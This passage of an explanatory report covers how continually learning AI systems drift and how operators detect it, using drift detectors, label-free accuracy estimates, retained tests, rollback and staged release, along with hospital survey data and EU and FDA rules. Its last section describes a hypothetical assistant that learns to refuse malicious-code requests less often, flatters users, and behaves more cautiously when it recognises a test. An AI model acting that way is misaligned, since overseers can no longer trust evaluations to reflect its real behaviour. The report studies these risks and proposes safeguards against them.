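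### Does an alarm lead to better predictions?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that operators can rarely verify an alarm, because real data doesn't record when the relation changed. A slow, steady change may not happen at any single moment, and how large a change appears depends on where the detector divides old data from new. Better predictions after an alarm don't prove that the alarm was right either, because frequent alarms lead to frequent retraining, which can improve predictions even when the alarms are false.

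The tests used 11 real or partly real data streams. On the electricity data, repeating the last answer was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a decision tree that was reset after each ADWIN alarm. Resetting a simple classifier on a fixed schedule often worked as well as resetting it after alarms from DDM or ADWIN. But on a stream of insect data with sudden changes, scheduled resets gave 54.2% accuracy, while resets after ADWIN alarms gave 63.2%.

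The type of model mattered more than the detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues retrained two random forests (models that combine many decision trees) from scratch on a fixed schedule, one on only recent data and the other on all data so far. When two continuously updated forests had to follow the same schedule, the most accurate model on every stream was one of the two retrained forests, but an operator would have to know in advance which one to choose.

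These results weaken the case for using a detector to decide when to retrain, at least where retraining takes few resources and labels arrive quickly. Alarms are still useful when the right response might be to repair a sensor or stop using the predictions.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

When outcomes take months to arrive, some methods estimate current accuracy from unlabelled data. Importance weighting starts with older labelled cases and gives more weight to those that resemble recent inputs. For example, a classifier might be right on 95% of daytime photographs and 75% of night ones. If night photographs rise from 20% to 50% of inputs, its estimated accuracy falls from 91% to 85%. But if the night scenes also change and accuracy on them falls to 50%, the estimate stays at 85% while true accuracy is 72.5%.

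*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance-estimation methods commonly assume the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. They can therefore estimate the effect of a shift in inputs, but generally not the effect of concept drift, which is often what the operator most needs to know.

A simpler estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. In the table of 1,000 soup forecasts at the start of this report, average confidence was 82%, but only 73% of the forecasts were right. The estimate is too high by exactly the amount of the model's overconfidence, so operators can't use it to detect overconfidence.

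Updating a model can make estimates of its accuracy worse over time. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a correction that uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold. If a model is right on 80% of the labelled examples, they choose the threshold that 80% of its predictions on those examples exceed. The share of new predictions above that threshold is the accuracy estimate. But updating by entropy minimisation can push nearly every prediction above the threshold, so the estimate approaches 100% even as the model collapses.

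A reference that doesn't depend on a model's current predictions can help estimate its error rate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a radar model's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. As the mix of predicted labels moved away from the training mix, most of the estimated error rates stayed within 10 percentage points of the true ones. A competing method was more sensitive to the shift. However, a fixed training mix can be a misleading reference if the true mix of objects changes.

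*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a second, general-purpose model to help estimate the first model's performance. It combines the two models' predictions into a substitute for the true labels and measures how well the first model agrees with that substitute. This improved on earlier estimates, but two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator to predict a model's accuracy from measures of how far the data has shifted. The evaluator still needs a small amount of labelled data to adapt to each new model.

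### Checks from outside the model

An operator can compare the updated model with a frozen copy to find, without any labels, the most their accuracies could differ. If the two disagree on 3% of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than 3 percentage points. To find the exact difference on 10,000 cases, the operator needs labels only for the 300 disagreements, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, such as those that follow a change in the world.

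Human labels can reveal shared errors if the operator chooses the cases at random. With 400 labels and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500 labels.

Overconfidence can be much easier to detect. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 200 randomly chosen predictions, about ten should be wrong. If its true accuracy is 80%, about 40 would be wrong, far more than chance would explain. An operator who has people check only uncertain predictions would never see these errors.

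Operators can detect collapse without labels by tracking how often the model predicts each class. In the fog experiment by Nielen and colleagues, this would have revealed the excess of geyser predictions, while average confidence would have made the model appear to be improving. The method is less useful when one class really does become more common, or when errors cancel out in the totals.

### Retained tests and internal changes

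A retained test set contains cases with known answers that the system never trains on. Testing the system on these cases after every update is the most direct way to detect forgetting. The results can also show whether the system's confidence on old material still matches its accuracy.

Comparing a model's answers to each question before and after an update makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the model's score on 500 questions falls from 90% to 88%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, chance could easily explain the drop. But if the questions were the same and the update broke 15 answers and fixed 5, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

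A large test can miss the loss of a rare skill. If only ten of the 500 questions cover that skill, losing it completely lowers the total score by at most 2 percentage points, so the operator needs a separate score for each important skill. Tests can also cover only failures that someone has thought of, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery before its GPT-4o update. An operator who uses the same questions to choose among hundreds of updates will eventually select some that score well on them only by chance. A second set of questions, used only occasionally, reduces this problem.

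For internal monitoring, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests identifying the features inside a language model that make it refuse harmful requests, then checking them after every batch of updates. This could be faster than testing thousands of requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's answers change. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed network, and the initiative acknowledges that tools for tracking them through training are not mature.

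Measuring how much a network has changed is not enough to detect forgetting. In Wu's language experiments, a large change could be harmless, and forgetting showed up more clearly on inputs in the affected language. An internal monitor therefore needs inputs from the tasks at risk of being forgotten, and evidence that the change it measures leads to worse answers.

### Rollback, resets and staged release

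An operator who finds a bad update can roll back to an earlier version. If a system updates every five hours and engineers discover a problem five days after it began, about 24 versions may contain it. To roll back, the engineers need saved versions from before the problem began, and a retained test or an outside record that shows when it began.

Restoring old weights doesn't remove mistaken lessons from the training data or an agent's notes, so the next update can bring the problem back. Rollback also discards anything useful the system learned in the meantime, and it can't undo treatments already given or prices already changed.

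Periodic resets, such as RDumb's, don't require the operator to notice a failure, but they work only if the starting version is still suitable and the system can relearn quickly. The insect data shows the harm resets do when these conditions don't hold.

Staged release limits how many people a bad update can affect. The operator gives the new version to a small group and compares its results with the old version's before extending it to everyone. However, an operator needs about 82,000 cases on each version for a good chance of detecting even a small rise in the failure rate, from 2.0% to 2.2%. A large video platform can collect these in minutes, but a hospital may need years. The trial also has to measure something other than the signal used in training, as the GPT-4o update showed.

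Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If the rules allow a test score to fall by half a point per update, 20 acceptable updates can lower it by 10 points. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference shows the total decline.

### What engineers and hospitals report

Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers described simple precautions, such as retraining models frequently, keeping older versions to fall back on, and adding fixed rules to block known bad outputs. They also described alert fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore alarms because so many are false or trivial. Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common each practice is.

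Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% obtained models from their medical-records supplier, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked the models for bias.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice drift. A hospital could count as having evaluated a model after a single check, and a check of only the model's ranking would miss the loss of calibration that studies of hospital models have found. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to evaluate their models, so failures may last longest at hospitals with fewer staff to look for them.

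### Legal duties for systems that go on learning

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout their lives. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale.

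A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of the system, but under Article 43, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

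The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications.

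The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that engineers make. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain scan-reading software on images from new machines and release each version only if it passes a specified test. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, but the conditions of an approved plan are.

Neither the AI Act nor the guidance sets a general numerical limit on drift. Developers have to choose the measures and limits for each system, so the protection depends heavily on whether their tests cover the failures that matter.

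### When a safety evaluation expires

Safety testers usually examine one version of a model, and their results apply as long as users get that version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this reasoning fails when a model learns from users, because after enough updates nobody is using the version that was tested.

The initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software during testing. Some users then object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even if no one attacks it. It may also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

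The argument is logically sound, because a test of one version can't guarantee the behaviour of another. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. A harmless update to a product catalogue may not affect refusals, while a small amount of training on the wrong examples could weaken them. The initiative also says that continual learning at scale has not yet reached the most advanced language models. But agents with fixed weights can change their behaviour through saved notes, so an evaluation of the weights alone may also go out of date.

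One proposed response is a drift bound, a limit on how far a system may change from the tested version. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The initiative also proposes detailed logs of what the system learned, continuous monitoring by regulators, and separate components for safety behaviour and new learning.

It is hard to decide what a drift bound should measure. If one request in 1,000 asks for help with a weapon, a model could start answering all of them and stay within a 1% limit on changed answers, while a harmless change in writing style could exceed that limit. Separate limits for dangerous requests would work better, but they need large tests. Even if a model refuses all 200 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 1.5%.

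Frequent testing could also make the system better at passing tests without making it safer, if it learns from them as it does from other conversations. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, as researchers did when they used Vietnamese to measure loss of plasticity. They would still need some unannounced tests that resemble ordinary use, in case the system has learned from its users to behave differently when a request looks like a test.
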